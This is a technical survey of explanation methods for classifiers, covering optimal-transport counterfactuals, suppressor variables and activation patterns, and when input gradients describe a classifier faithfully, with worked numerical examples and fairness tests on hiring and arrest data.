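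If the two groups are the same size and the map is exact, the women's counterparts are precisely the men in the data. The two parts of the flipset are then equally large if and only if the program hires as many women as men. Even if the parts are equal, they can be a warning sign when both are large. Black and colleagues tested a program whose training method was meant to equalise hiring rates, using an artificial dataset whose only features were hair length and work experience. The women it hired while rejecting their male counterparts had much longer hair than the women it rejected while hiring their counterparts.

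For these tests, Black and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns a woman's features into a man's while a second network is trained to distinguish the results from real men. They chose this over an exact plan, which covers only the people in the sample, requires a lot of computation for large samples, and in their trials changed drastically from one sample to the next. They added a weighted transport cost to the generator's usual objective. Among generators that reproduced the distribution of men exactly, the one with the lowest transport cost would be an optimal map. In practice the match is approximate, and the counterparts are synthetic men. As a check, they trained the generator to map a distribution to itself. A perfect map would produce no flips, but theirs produced 167 in one direction and 148 in the other.

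They applied the method to four datasets: the hiring data, law-school records, another artificial set, and the Chicago Strategic Subject List, which holds arrest data for predicting who will be involved in a shooting. Models trained on the Chicago data had shown little racial bias, so the researchers built a biased one. It marked people as high risk using only age and past narcotics arrests, and narcotics arrests are correlated with race. Of the 3,683 black subjects it marked as high risk, 1,290 became low risk when mapped to white counterparts. Of the 37,877 it marked as low risk, only 4 became high risk. Among the 1,290, narcotics arrests changed the most, and the most consistently, of any feature.

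FlipTest thus recovered a deliberately planted bias. This is a fair first test, but an easy one, because the rule was linear and used two features. The generator also only approximates the optimal transport plan. On these data its average transport cost was 1.64, less than the 2.04 of an exact optimal plan for a sample of 2,000. No plan between the same two groups can have a lower cost than the optimal one, so either the generated people did not fully match the white subjects, or the small sample made the optimal cost look higher than it is for the whole population.

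A second test on the Chicago data shows a side effect of requiring the map to cover the whole target group. Black and colleagues mapped only people whose true label was high risk. These were 5,335 black subjects of widely varying ages and 629 white subjects, nearly all young, so the map paired some older black subjects with much younger white counterparts. The classifier relied heavily on age and marked those counterparts as high risk, which put 102 people into the negative flipset. Black and colleagues warn practitioners about this behaviour, which comes from the same constraint that sent 3 to 10 in the four-point example. The gap between a person and their transport partner may reflect who happens to be in the other group.

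### When the pairing agrees with a causal model

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) generalized this approach into a definition in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*. Let S be an attribute with finitely many values, such as gender, and let X be all the other features. A transport-based counterfactual model has a transport plan for every pair of values s and s′, and the plans must meet three conditions. The plan from s to s′ must pair the distribution of X among people with S = s with its distribution among people with S = s′. The plan from a group to itself must leave everyone in place. The plan from s′ to s must be the reverse of the plan from s to s′.

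De Lara and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Changing his gender but keeping his measurements would give a very untypical woman. They estimated the optimal transport map for squared Euclidean cost from the measurements of 247 men and 260 women. The map pairs Bob with a woman who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Like Bob, she is tall for her group.

The definition does not require the plan to be optimal. Pairing each woman with all men in equal parts satisfies it, although every woman then has the same partners and the plan gives no information specific to her. This freedom can be abused to make a classifier look fair. A classifier is fair under a plan if it treats everyone the same as their partners. Any classifier that approves equal shares of both groups is fair under some plan, because one can pair approved women with approved men and refused women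 with refused men. De Lara and colleagues prove this and conclude that whoever uses a plan must be able to justify it. They favour optimal plans because these keep partners as similar as possible, in the spirit of Lewis's nearest worlds.

They also give conditions under which an optimal plan yields the same counterfactuals as a causal model. A structural causal model uses an equation to compute each variable from its direct causes and unobserved background causes. To compute a counterfactual, Judea Pearl's procedure infers the background causes from the observed data, sets the attribute to its new value, and recomputes everything that depends on it. In one model of the law-school data, for example, a student's exam score is b + wS + U, where S is 0 for black and 1 for white students, b and w are constants, and U stands for everything else. To find the score a black student would have had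 as white, we keep U and add w. The grade average follows a similar equation, so every black student's score changes by one constant and their grade average by another.

The theorem makes five assumptions.

1. The causal relations contain no loops.
2. No feature is a cause of the attribute, and no hidden cause influences both the attribute and the features.
3. Once we know the attribute, each combination of features is compatible with only one setting of the background causes.
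4. The features have a probability density in each group, and their average squared size is finite.
5. The map that sends each person to their causal counterfactual is the gradient of a convex function.

Under these assumptions, the causal counterfactuals are the partners that the optimal plan for squared Euclidean cost assigns. The proof is short. The second assumption ensures that the causal map carries the whole of one group onto the whole of the other. A theorem that Cuesta and Matrán proved in 1989 and Brenier in 1991, with an extension by McCann in 1995, does the rest. When the first group has a density, exactly one gradient of a convex function carries it onto the second, and that function is the optimal map. (On a line, such gradients are simply the functions that never decrease, which is why squared cost kept the order of the four points.)

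The result depends mostly on the fifth assumption, which we cannot check without the causal model, and we used transport because we lacked that model. De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which causal models satisfy the assumption. Linear models like the one for law students do, because they move everyone by a fixed vector v, and the map x ↦ x + v is the gradient of ½‖x‖² + v·x. On the law-school data, the two methods gave fairly similar counterfactuals, but the causal model produced some grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, and the estimated transport map gave poor partners to students far from the bulk of the data.

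De Lara and colleagues also give a case in which only the fifth assumption fails. The features are x₁ = U₁ and x₂ = S × x₁² + U₂, so changing S from 0 to 1 adds x₁² to the second feature. Take two people with S = 0, at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Their causal counterfactuals are (3, 9) and (0, 3), and the total squared distance is 81 + 0 = 81. Swapping the two counterfactuals reduces it to 18 + 45 = 63. An optimal plan cannot contain pairs whose total squared distance a swap would reduce, so it matches at least some people with a point other than their causal counterfactual. This error cannot be detected from the observed data, because the causal map and the optimal transport map both carry the first group exactly onto the second.

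### Pairing the classes of the label

FlipTest and the theorem both switch an attribute such as gender or race. When Black and colleagues took the true label into account, they held it fixed and paired high-risk people with high-risk people. A counterfactual explanation of a classifier has to change the label, pairing "smiling" with "not smiling" or "repaid" with "defaulted". The calculation is the same, although the number of plans grows quickly with the number of classes, and ten digits already give 45 pairs. However, the credibility of the theorem's second assumption changes.

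This assumption usually holds for gender, because a person's income does not cause their gender. When the label replaces the attribute, the assumption is that the label produces the features and that nothing hidden influences both. Handwritten digits come close to meeting it, because the writer decides to write a 3 before producing the pixels. Photographs of faces are less clear, because a smile affects the pixels but an annotator chooses the label by looking at them.

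For loans the order is reversed, since income and debt help determine whether a borrower repays. If we apply Pearl's procedure to a borrower who defaulted and set the label to "repaid", income and debt stay the same, because changing an effect does not change its causes. A transport plan would instead pair the borrower with different features. The assumption fails completely if the classes come from the classifier's decisions instead of true labels, because the features then determine the label by definition.

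We can still compute the plan in such cases, and it shows how two populations correspond. But it does not imply that any change in circumstances would have given the borrower the partner's features.

### Dynamic transport and backtracking

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) deals with images, for which computing an exact table of pairs is infeasible. A neural network computes a velocity for every point at every moment, and following these velocities for one unit of time turns random noise into realistic images. The velocities depend on attributes such as age or disease. To obtain a counterfactual, the method follows an image backwards to its noise under the actual attributes, then forwards again under the changed ones. Because every class is linked to the same noise, the method doesn't need a separate plan for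 each pair of classes.

In a test with known answers, each case was a point on an ellipse, and the task was to infer where the point would lie at other angles. The average error was 0.76 per cent, compared with 607 per cent for an earlier model by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. Most of that improvement came from changes other than optimal transport, because the same kind of network without it had an error of 2.30 per cent.

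De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also switched attributes in chest X-rays, including whether the patient had a disease, which a diagnostic classifier might predict. They assume that the disease label is one of the causes of the image, as pairing by label requires. The transport version did better than the plain one when they switched race and worse when they switched disease. They suggest that hidden common causes or a poor approximation to the optimal plan may explain the worse result, and they caution that good scores on real images do not establish causal validity.

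The two-step map also need not be the optimal plan between the classes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues state that it preserves order in a generalised sense, meaning that the difference between two inputs and the difference between their counterfactuals never point in opposing directions. This is true for one feature but can fail for two. Suppose that the map to the first class turns noise (u, v) into (9u, v) and the map to the second turns it into (5u + 4v, 4u + 5v). Both are gradients of convex functions, as the theory requires. The inputs (0, 0) and (9, −2) come from the noise (0, 0) and (1, −2), so their counterfactuals are (0, 0) and (−3, −6). The two differences point in opposing directions, because their inner product is −27 + 12 = −15. Swapping the two counterfactuals would lower the total squared distance from 160 to 130. The method still gives a single answer once the noise distribution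 is fixed, because each of the two steps is unique.

*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which are better suited than Pearl's to labels that the features produce. Suppose one stop signal halts two production lines in a factory, and we want to know whether line B would have kept running if line A had. Pearl's procedure forces line A to run but leaves the signal on, so line B stays stopped. Under backtracking, line A could only have kept running if the signal had been off, so line B would have run too. Similarly, for a borrower to have repaid a loan, something beforehand would have had to be different, so backtracking allows income and debt to change.

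Liu and colleagues assume that the whole causal model is known. They work out the probability of each setting of the background causes that could have produced the observation. Then they move this distribution, at the least average squared distance, to settings that would have produced the desired outcome under the same equations. In one of their artificial models, with ten variables, none of the counterfactuals from Pearl's procedure could have arisen under the original equations.

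Their first theorem is useful beyond backtracking. It shows that when the moved distribution can take any form as long as the outcome holds, the optimal plan sends each setting to the nearest admissible one, so transport reduces to a separate nearest-point search for each setting. In the four-point example, if the plan were allowed to leave 10 empty, both 0 and 3 would go to 4. A transport counterfactual therefore depends on the other inputs because the plan must reproduce the whole target class. Minimising an average cost alone would not create this dependence. Liu and colleagues also study a version that requires the new background causes to be statistically independent of one another, which makes the moves depend on each other again. In one example, this requirement reduced two equally likely counterfactual outcomes to one.

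### Other explanations called global

Many papers use "global" for a single change that applies to many inputs. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) defines a global counterfactual as x + d, with the same shift vector d for every x. GLOBE-CE, by Ley and colleagues, moves all inputs in the same direction, but the distance can differ for each input. *Unifying Perspectives* also allows a separate shift vector for each group of inputs, and its optimiser finds the groups and the vectors at the same time.

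All these methods search for changes to the input that change the classifier's prediction. Suppose a classifier puts numbers above 3.5 in class B. A single shift that moves both 0 and 3 into class B must be more than 3.5, because the input farthest from the boundary sets its length, and 3 then ends up above 6.5. The points 4 and 10 do not affect the shift. A transport plan chooses all its pairings jointly but can move each input in its own direction. The two kinds of explanation look alike when one class is a shifted copy of the other, as in the linear model of the law students, because the optimal map for squared cost then moves every input by the same vector.

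Distributional counterfactuals move a whole population until the classifier's outputs have a desired distribution. A lender might ask how its pool of applicants would have to change for the predicted risks to look like those of a safer group. Lei You, Lele Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, search for a set of new inputs that satisfies two limits with a chosen level of confidence, one on the transport cost between the new and original inputs and one on the transport cost between the new and target outputs. For the inputs, they average the cost over many one-dimensional projections, where finding the optimal plan only requires sorting.

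For 100 applicants from the German Credit data, the method lowered the average predicted risk from 31.3 to 17.5 per cent while keeping the distribution of each feature similar. Moving inputs in a shared direction, as GLOBE-CE does, can distort the population much more. On another credit dataset, with a neural network as the classifier, GLOBE-CE obtained the desired prediction for 96 per cent of the inputs, but the transport cost between the old and new populations was 8.5. The distributional method obtained it for 98 per cent, with a transport cost of 0.2.

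That method needs the classifier's gradient, which decision trees and many other classifiers for tabular data do not have. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same objective but replaces the gradient steps with trial and error. Once the transport plans are fixed, the objective is a sum with one term per input. Each round therefore generates several candidate populations by altering only the inputs with the largest terms, then keeps the best candidate, or the current population if no candidate improves on it.

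Distributional counterfactuals use transport to measure how far the population of inputs has moved and how well the outputs match their target. They do not pair the inputs with real members of another class. The new inputs only have to stay close to the old ones and produce the target outputs, so for an image network, a population of adversarial examples could meet both conditions.

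## A worked example in which the two kinds disagree

A local counterfactual and a transport counterfactual can point in different directions even with just two Gaussian classes whose features are correlated. This example uses the best possible classifier, so a badly placed boundary cannot explain the disagreement.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, although normal blood pressure depends on age. In this version, which uses invented numbers, x₁ is a person's blood pressure and x₂ is their age, both in standard deviations from the average healthy person. Healthy people have mean (0, 0) and ill people have mean (2, 0). Within each class both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The two classes are equally common.

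### The best classifier and its two counterfactuals

The classifier with the fewest errors picks the class with the higher density at x. As its score we can take the logarithm of the ill density divided by the healthy density. Because the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and the score is linear, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. The inverse of Σ has 1/0.36 = 2.78 on its diagonal and −0.8/0.36 = −2.22 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives w = (5.56, −4.44). The score is zero midway between the means, at (1, 0), so

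f(x) = 5.56x₁ − 4.44x₂ − 5.56.

The average healthy person, at (0, 0), has a score of −5.56. The nearest boundary point, calculated with the closed form for linear scores, is (0.61, −0.49), at a distance of 0.78. The smallest change that would give this person the diagnosis is therefore a combination of higher blood pressure and lower age.

The optimal transport plan for squared Euclidean cost moves every healthy person by (2, 0). Under any plan, the average displacement is the difference between the class means, (2, 0). The average squared length of the displacements is at least the squared length of their average, which is 4. Moving everyone by (2, 0) achieves this minimum, and any plan with varying displacements exceeds it. The plan therefore pairs the average healthy person with the average ill person, who is the same age. The path between them crosses the boundary at (1, 0), a distance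 of 1 from the average healthy person.

The angle between the two directions is about 39 degrees, since its tangent is 4.44/5.56 = 0.8. It is the same for every healthy person whom the classifier gets right. (With plain distance as the cost there are many optimal plans, but they all move people along the blood pressure axis, for a similar reason.)

The local counterfactual is a plausible input here, since the density at (0.61, −0.49) is 89 per cent of the density at (1, 0). As in other tables with overlapping classes, it is also not clearly misclassified.

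### A feature that cancels noise

Age has the same distribution in both classes, so knowing only a person's age doesn't help to predict the disease. The classifier uses it to correct the blood pressure reading. We can write the score as

f(x) = 5.56 × (x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 1),

where 0.8x₂ is the normal blood pressure for a healthy person of that age. Subtracting it reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6. The error rate is 4.8 per cent with the correction, compared with 15.9 per cent for the best classifier that uses blood pressure alone.

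Statisticians call a feature like age in this example a suppressor variable. It has no association with the class, but it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

In these data, age is also independent of the classifier's score, because blood pressure tends to rise with age by just the amount that the classifier subtracts for age. Yet changing only the age on the form does change the score, and lowering age by 1.25 is enough to flip the decision for the average healthy person. If the person really were that much younger, and blood pressure followed the correlation, it would be lower by 1 and the score would stay the same. The local counterfactual correctly describes the effect of editing the form.

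### Changing the distance

The two directions coincide if we measure changes by the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) for a change δ. By this measure, a change is larger if the data vary little in its direction. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.34 in the direction where both features rise equally and 0.45 where one rises as the other falls. The change (0.61, −0.49) lies mostly in the second direction and has a Mahalanobis length of 1.74, compared with 1.67 for (1, 0).

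In general, the smallest Mahalanobis change that reaches a linear boundary is

δ = −f(x) × Σw / (wᵀΣw).

For the best classifier, Σw is μ₁ − μ₀, so the local counterfactual now moves along the difference between the class means. The transport plan stays the same, because the argument about average displacements also holds for the squared Mahalanobis distance. But computing Σ requires the data, so this local counterfactual no longer depends on the classifier alone.

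Under the Euclidean distance, the two directions coincide if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance σ², since w is then (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ². Weaker conditions can be enough for particular class means. In this example, if blood pressure and age were uncorrelated, age would have zero weight whatever the variances. The directions also coincide when the means differ along a principal axis of the shared covariance. With means (0, 0) and (2, 2), the weights are (1.11, 1.11) even though the correlation is still 0.8.

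Rescaling each feature separately does not generally solve the problem, because it ignores the correlation between features. Over both classes together, the standard deviations are 1.41 for blood pressure and 1 for age. If we divide each feature by its standard deviation, the Euclidean counterfactual becomes (0.76, −0.30), which still lowers the age and is 22 degrees from the transport direction.

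The smallest change in Manhattan distance alters only the feature with the largest weight. Here it raises blood pressure by 1, which matches the transport direction exactly. If we first divide each feature by its median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, the two directions agree in every two-feature problem of this kind. Within a class, the ratio of the scaled weights is 1 to |c|, where c is the correlation, so the suppressor always has the smaller weight.

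That protection can fail with three features. Suppose two features each contain the class signal (−1 or 1), a shared disturbance with variance 1, and separate noise with variance 0.1. A third feature contains only the disturbance and its own noise, also with variance 0.1. The best weights are in the ratio 11 : 11 : −20. The third feature has the largest weight even after scaling, so the counterfactual under the recommended distance changes only this feature, the suppressor.

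### Weights and patterns

This problem arose when researchers trained linear classifiers on brain recordings to distinguish mental states and treated the channels with large weights as the places where those states arise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights could cut in the wrong place. In their two-Gaussian example, the class means differ by 3 in the first channel and are equal in the second, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The local and transport directions would be 63 degrees apart in this example.

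They propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The weights show how to calculate the score from the features, while the pattern shows how strongly each feature reflects the score. Suppose each feature is a multiple of the score plus noise that is uncorrelated with the score. The multiples are then the entries of

a = Σₓw / Var(f(x)),

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the example of blood pressure and age, Σₓw is (7.56, 0) and the variance of the score is 42.0, so the pattern is (0.18, 0). It points in the same direction as the transport plan. This holds for any two Gaussian classes with a common covariance, because Haufe and colleagues show that the best classifier's pattern is then proportional to the difference between the class means, and the transport plan moves everyone by that difference.

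They also state that weights are proportional to patterns only if the features are uncorrelated. This condition is too strict, and the classes with means (0, 0) and (2, 2) are a counterexample.

In a simulation, Haufe and colleagues arranged 64 channels in a grid and placed a class signal in two corners and a stronger distracting signal in two corners, with one corner shared. Over 100 datasets, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the class signal. A penalty that favours zero weights raised this to 0.65, and a penalty on squared weights raised it to 0.76. The patterns calculated from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99, so taking the data's covariance into account helped much more than simplifying the classifier. All the classifiers still gave large weights to the corner with only the distracting signal.

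The covariance of each channel with the class label, which can be computed without a classifier, recovered the pattern equally well. For the best classifier of two Gaussian classes, the match is exact up to scale. The pattern shows that blood pressure differs between healthy and ill people, but not that the classifier corrects for age.

### How explanation methods treat suppressors

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what many explanation methods return for two Gaussian classes with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If the variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, this is our example shifted one unit to the left. They call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so an explanation method should assign no importance to a suppressor.

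The input gradient fails this test because it equals the weights. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs around an input, fails for the same reason. The same is true of integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input, and permutation importance, which measures how much worse predictions get when one feature is shuffled. SHAP, which divides the score among features using a rule from game theory, also credits the suppressor.

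The pattern passes, and so does the method FIRM, which calculates the average score at each value of a feature and measures how much that average varies. In our example, the average score is the same at every age, so FIRM gives age no importance. Wilming and colleagues say such methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data. But using correlations cannot be enough, because by their own calculation a version of SHAP that uses them still credits the suppressor.

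They also show that the nearest Euclidean counterfactual changes the suppressor, although their printed formula has an error and gives a point off the boundary. For the average healthy person it gives (0.39, −0.49) in our coordinates, where the score is −1.2. The correct point is (0.61, −0.49), which also changes the suppressor, so their conclusion still holds. They then say that reaching a counterfactual decision always involves changing the suppressor. In this two-feature problem, that is true of the nearest Euclidean counterfactual but not of the nearest Manhattan one.

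Wilming and colleagues warn that someone might wrongly infer from the counterfactual that the suppressor causally influences the classifier's decision. I don't think that inference is wrong, because changing the age entry alone can flip the decision. But it would be a mistake to infer that age influences the disease, or is even associated with it.

This matters when the changed feature is a protected attribute. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a hiring model may give weight to such an attribute either because it predicts job performance or because it helps remove irrelevant variation from another feature. The law-school counterfactuals that changed students' race therefore show that the network depended on race, but not which role race played. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks. A network may use a watermark as a shortcut to the class, or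 subtract it to recover the picture underneath, and feature attributions alone cannot distinguish the two.

Requiring an association with the class also has a drawback. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example of two features that are informative only together, so a test that considers one feature at a time would exclude both. A suppressor also becomes informative once another feature is known. Age does so because both age and the disease affect blood pressure. If two people have the same high blood pressure, the younger one is more likely to be ill. Distinguishing a suppressor from a feature that acts on the class jointly with another therefore requires some causal knowledge.

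### Tests with whitened data and local patterns

Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If we whiten with the shared covariance, the Euclidean distance between transformed inputs equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether whitening improves 16 feature-attribution methods. Their classifiers had to distinguish T-shapes from L-shapes in 8-by-8-pixel images, and they smoothed the background noise so that background pixels acted as suppressors. They then trained new classifiers on images whitened in different ways.

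Explanations were less accurate on the smoothed backgrounds than on uncorrelated ones. Three closely related whitening techniques restored the average accuracy almost completely. Cholesky whitening, which leaves the first feature unchanged and removes from each later feature whatever the earlier ones predict, helped less. The benefit also varied by explanation method and classifier type.

The Gaussian example suggests one reason for the uneven results. If we whiten blood pressure and age symmetrically, with the inverse square root of Σ, the best weights become (2.98, −1.49). The second weight is half the size of the first, down from 0.8 times, but it is not zero because the whitened "age" contains some blood pressure. Cholesky whitening with blood pressure first gives (2, −2.67), which makes the second feature look more important than it did originally. To recover the transport direction,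 we have to convert the whitened direction back to the original features, as the Mahalanobis calculation does.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to curved boundaries. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the classifier around one input and converts the weights into a pattern using the nearby data. In the paper's example, the sign of the product of two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, determines the class. The features are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, where d is a disturbance. The best classifier removes d from the first two features and multiplies the results, so its input gradient is proportional to (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). Its derivative with respect to the third feature, a suppressor, is therefore non-zero unless the two signals are equal.

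PatternLocal reduced the suppressor's attribution almost to zero in a simulation of this problem, and it outperformed the other methods on a benchmark of images with correlated backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues also give a proof that the attribution is exactly zero for any weighting that depends only on distance from the input. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole population, and weighting the data changes them. If the weighting is concentrated very close to the input, the weighted data vary almost equally in every direction, and the pattern becomes nearly proportional to the gradient again. The correction therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough that the weighted data are still correlated.

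## When a gradient describes the classifier faithfully

Calling an input gradient faithful may mean that it gives the score's response to very small changes, that it points to the nearest part of the decision boundary, or that it points towards the other class in the data. The claim about small changes is true by definition wherever the score is differentiable. The claim about the boundary depends on how much the gradient changes between the input and the boundary. The claim about the other class can fail even for a linear score, as the example of blood pressure and age showed, and needs a separate argument about transport plans.

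### Small changes

A gradient can describe small changes correctly but mislead about larger ones. Suppose the bank adds 0.01 × sin(1000 × income) to its formula. No score moves by more than 0.01, so almost every decision stays the same. But the derivative with respect to income now ranges from −9.4 to 10.6, and at the applicant's income of £30,000 it is about −5.4. The gradient correctly shows that another pound of income would lower the score slightly, but another £16,000 would still get the applicant the loan.

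Classifiers with many classes usually turn their class scores into probabilities with a function that depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score changes each score's gradient without changing any probability. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that the gradients of standard classifiers can be altered arbitrarily without affecting their accuracy or training loss, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts. DeepFool uses the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, which a shared addition doesn't affect, though a rapid wave like the bank's can still change it.

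### From the gradient to the boundary

To locate the boundary, we have to limit how fast the gradient can change. Let K be a curvature bound, meaning that the gradients at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. The score then differs from its linear approximation by at most Kr²/2 over a step of length r.

Write s for the size of the score at the input and g for the length of the gradient there. No step of length r can reach the boundary if gr + Kr²/2 is less than s. A step along the line of the gradient, in the direction that moves the score towards zero, must have reached it once gr − Kr²/2 equals s. Solving for r in each case puts the distance to the nearest boundary point between

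(√(g² + 2Ks) − g) / K and (g − √(g² − 2Ks)) / K.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives both limits for Euclidean and other distances. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) had already computed a lower limit of this kind by numerical optimisation.

If the score is s = 1, the gradient has length g = 2 and the curvature is at most K = 0.5, the boundary is between 0.47 and 0.54 away. The linear step has length s/g = 0.5. As K shrinks to zero, both limits approach s/g, which is the exact distance when the score is linear.

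The upper limit exists only if 2Ks is no greater than g², which here means a curvature of at most 2. Above that, the gradient does not guarantee that a boundary exists. If the curvature can be as high as 8, for example, the score after a step of length t might be 1 − 2t + 4t², which starts at 1 with slope −2, as required, but never falls below 0.75. The lower limit does not need this condition, so we still know that no step shorter than 0.31 changes the class.

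A similar argument limits the error in direction. At the nearest boundary point, the gradient must lie along the line back to the input, since otherwise another boundary point would be closer. Between the input and that point, the gradient changes by at most K times the distance between them. The sine of the angle between the gradient's line at the input and the shortest route is therefore at most K times that distance, divided by g. In the example with curvature 0.5, this allows an angle of about 8 degrees. For the score xy − 1 at the input (3, 1), where DeepFool's answer was slightly too long, K is 1. By these formulas, the distance to the boundary must be between 0.58 and 0.71, and the angle can be at most 13 degrees. The true values are 0.66 and 12 degrees.

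Finding a valid K for a deep network is the hard part. Entesari and colleagues compute one layer by layer. If an inner function has slope at most L₁ and curvature at most K₁, and the outer function has bounds L₂ and K₂, the curvature of their composition is at most L₂K₁ + K₂L₁². When each layer has slope and curvature of at most 1, the bound grows by 1 with each layer, so it is 10 for ten layers. If the slope can be 2 and the curvature limit stays at 1, the bound is 28 after three layers. Limiting each layer's slope therefore helps to control curvature too.

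None of this applies directly to networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The score of such a network is linear within each of many small regions, and its gradient jumps where two regions meet, so no finite K holds. If the nearest boundary point is in the same region as the input, the gradient leads exactly to it. Otherwise the gradient guarantees nothing about the boundary, because a score that falls from 1 with slope −2 may become flat at 0.2 and never reach 0.

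### What an explanation rules out

The gradient alone does not provide a bound on the classifier's curvature. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much we can learn from an explanation without such additional knowledge of the classifier.

Günther and colleagues start from the set of functions that the score might be, given what we know about the classifier. We learn the score at one input and discard every function with a different value there. Then we receive the explanation and discard every function that would not have produced it. They call the explanation non-trivial if it eliminates at least one function, and informative if the remaining set also has lower Rademacher complexity.

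Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. We draw random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and pick the function in the set whose values agree best with the labels. Agreement is the average of label times value, and the complexity is the average of this best agreement over many draws. If the functions consistent with the explanation can fit random labels as well as the original set could, the explanation has not narrowed down how the classifier behaves on other inputs.

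Take a single feature between −1 and 1, every value being equally likely, and suppose we know that the score is 0 at x = 0 and that its slope never exceeds 1 in size. For one random input x, the best-fitting function reaches |x| with the right sign, so the complexity is the average of |x|, or 0.5. Now we learn that the gradient at x = 0 is zero. What this is worth depends on what else we know:

| Known about the score | Complexity before the gradient | Complexity after it |
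|---|---|---|
| It is linear | 0.5 | 0 |
| Curvature at most 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| Curvature at most 10 | 0.5 | 0.452 |
| Curvature at most 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4995 |
| Differentiable, with no limit on curvature | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the score can be flat for an arbitrarily short stretch around zero and then climb at full slope, so it gets as close to |x| as we like. Günther and colleagues use the same idea to prove that gradients are uninformative over the set of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1. They take the function that best fits the random labels and splice the true score into it inside a tiny ball around the explained input. The new function has the required gradient, and it fits the labels equally well because the ball is too small to contain any of the random inputs. The proof also works for functions that stay within a small margin of a straight line,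 like the bank's formula with its added wave.

Bounding the size of the gradient is not enough to make it informative, as the last row of the table illustrates, so a 1-Lipschitz score is not guaranteed to have informative gradients. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when both their size and their rate of change are bounded. Similarly, gradients are uninformative over the class of all polynomials, but informative if the degree and the coefficients are bounded.

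Günther and colleagues state in their abstract that counterfactual explanations are uninformative over differentiable functions, but they prove this only for what they call weak counterfactuals. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different predicted class, not necessarily the nearest one. Learning one leaves the complexity unchanged, because a function flexible enough to fit all the random labels can also fit one more point. The explanation becomes informative if we know that the score is Lipschitz and learn its value at the counterfactual, because every point in some neighbourhood of the counterfactual must then have the new class.

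A strong counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest input in another class. It is informative even if the classifier could be any continuous function, because it shows that every closer input has the same class as the original. The local counterfactuals defined earlier are strong, but DeepFool and the penalised search return weak ones, which lack this guarantee. A lower bound on the distance to the boundary, such as the one from curvature, can supply most of it. For example, if a search finds a counterfactual at distance 0.54 and the bound proves that no input within 0.47 has a different class, then the nearest counterfactual is between 0.47 and 0.54 away.

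The same contrast between points and regions appears in other methods. SHAP values are uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth but informative over shallow trees, given enough random inputs. A rule like "everyone in this income range gets the loan" is informative over trees of any depth if it has no exceptions. If it has exceptions, it is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth.

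Günther and colleagues therefore propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also attest that it holds in a neighbourhood. For a gradient, the supplier would state a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. They prove that this makes gradients informative over all differentiable functions with bounded slope. The attestation bounds the local curvature, so a bank could in principle calculate it for a smooth network with the layerwise method of Entesari and colleagues. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single decisions would be appropriate without such an addition under the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation.

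### Whether uninformative means useless

An explanation that is uninformative under this definition can still be useful. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have lent at an income of £45,001 with the same debt, the applicant learns one way to get the loan, however strange the formula is, but not whether £46,000 would also be enough. The definition measures only what the explanation reveals about other inputs, and when the features are continuous, a random input almost never equals the counterfactual. If incomes are in whole pounds, another applicant could match it exactly, and the explanation would then reduce the complexity a little.

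The definition also counts some nearly worthless explanations as informative. With curvature of up to 1,000 in the table above, learning the gradient lowers the complexity by only 0.1%, which is enough to meet the definition. A bank could also attest that its gradient changes at a rate of no more than 10,000, which would be true of the formula with the wave, and its explanation would qualify. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much curvature is possible before an explanation stops being useful in practice.

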